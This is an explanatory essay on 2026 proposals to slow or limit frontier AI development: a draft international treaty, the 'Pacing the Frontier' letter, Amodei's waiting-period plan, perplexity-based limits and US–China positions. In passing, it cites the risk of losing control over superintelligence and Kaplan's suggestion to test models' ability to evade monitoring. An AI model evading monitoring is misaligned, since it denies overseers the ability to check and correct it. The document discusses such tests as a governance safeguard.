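The proposal acknowledges that the treaty would give up useful technology, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaks of sensitive information. Its main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that many experts put the risk of human extinction at around 10%, and that no other industry could operate with such odds. Readers who put the risk far lower will think the treaty sacrifices much too much.

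The proposal also addresses the objection that a treaty could wait until the danger is clearer. It argues that nobody knows at what point models become dangerous, and that chips will be harder to track once there are more of them. The events of 2026 support the second point, since both the number of chips and AI's share in research have grown.

Their reply on authoritarianism is less convincing. They accept that governments could abuse a register of researchers and chips, but argue that the present course could leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence. That comparison supports their case only if superintelligence is likely without a treaty. It also does little to reassure a Chinese researcher whose government would gain an internationally approved reason to watch her. They suggest shared oversight and narrow powers, but leave most safeguards to national law.

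### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's waiting period

The proposals that attracted the most attention in 2026 would slow AI development without stopping it. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People with very different views could sign the letter because it left the decision about whether to use them for later.

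Building those tools raises difficult questions of definition. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the computing that companies use to make models more capable, but let them use more for safety. Because a company could escape such a limit by relabeling capability work as safety work, Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capability work.

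Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the letter's title in September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his plan begins with independent evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek an understanding with other countries. Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing.

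The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that legislation Amodei proposed on 30 November would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. It would also require companies to assess risks before training and allow the government to block unsafe models. Anthropic postponed its own next training run by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the wait.

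The proposal drew criticism from several critics. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would do so. Amodei considers a ban neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might continue developing such AI.

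The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but doubts it can be enforced. He thinks an unwilling company could satisfy a duty to report risks without revealing much, and that evaluators have not received the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the six-week delay, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The draft treaty at least addresses this weakness, because its inspectors would answer to rival governments.

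Amodei's plan also depends on the American lead over China, since he would slow down only as much as that lead allows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lead at six to seven months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, two 90-day waits would use up nearly all of that lead. ChinaTalk expects them to slow down too, because they learn so much from American models, and concludes that limits on American companies would shrink the lead without ending it. If that is right, the United States could begin slowing down without a treaty.

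In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that the US will ever consider its lead large enough to pace AI development. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and without a set figure the US can always judge its lead too small.

### Limiting results instead of computing

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes common limits based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would not go past a limit until they could monitor their models better. This measure avoids part of the problem with FLOP because efficiency gains would not weaken the limit. An improved algorithm would bring a company to it sooner.

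Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that it misses some gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet IT之家 reports that they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general ability index. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137, so the limit would have stopped it before o3, the more capable model. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring.

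The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning towards its limits, but not methods that leave the trained model unchanged, such as giving it more time to reason. The proposal names such methods as a threat to the scheme.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit AI training or admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, and neither signed the Call for Control, whose demands are far weaker. In 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but that promise involves no inspections and does not restrict AI development.

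The US government's review of new models before release is formally voluntary. Altman refers to "White House Accords" under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had defended the June order against Anthropic, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture".

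The United States has gone furthest in tracking chips. Its November rule requires suppliers to find out who uses foreign data centres, and Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Records collected under such measures could eventually help fill the treaty's register. But Washington collects them to keep computing power away from China, which gives Beijing a reason to hide its chips. This makes the treaty's first stage, a voluntary exchange of information, harder to reach.
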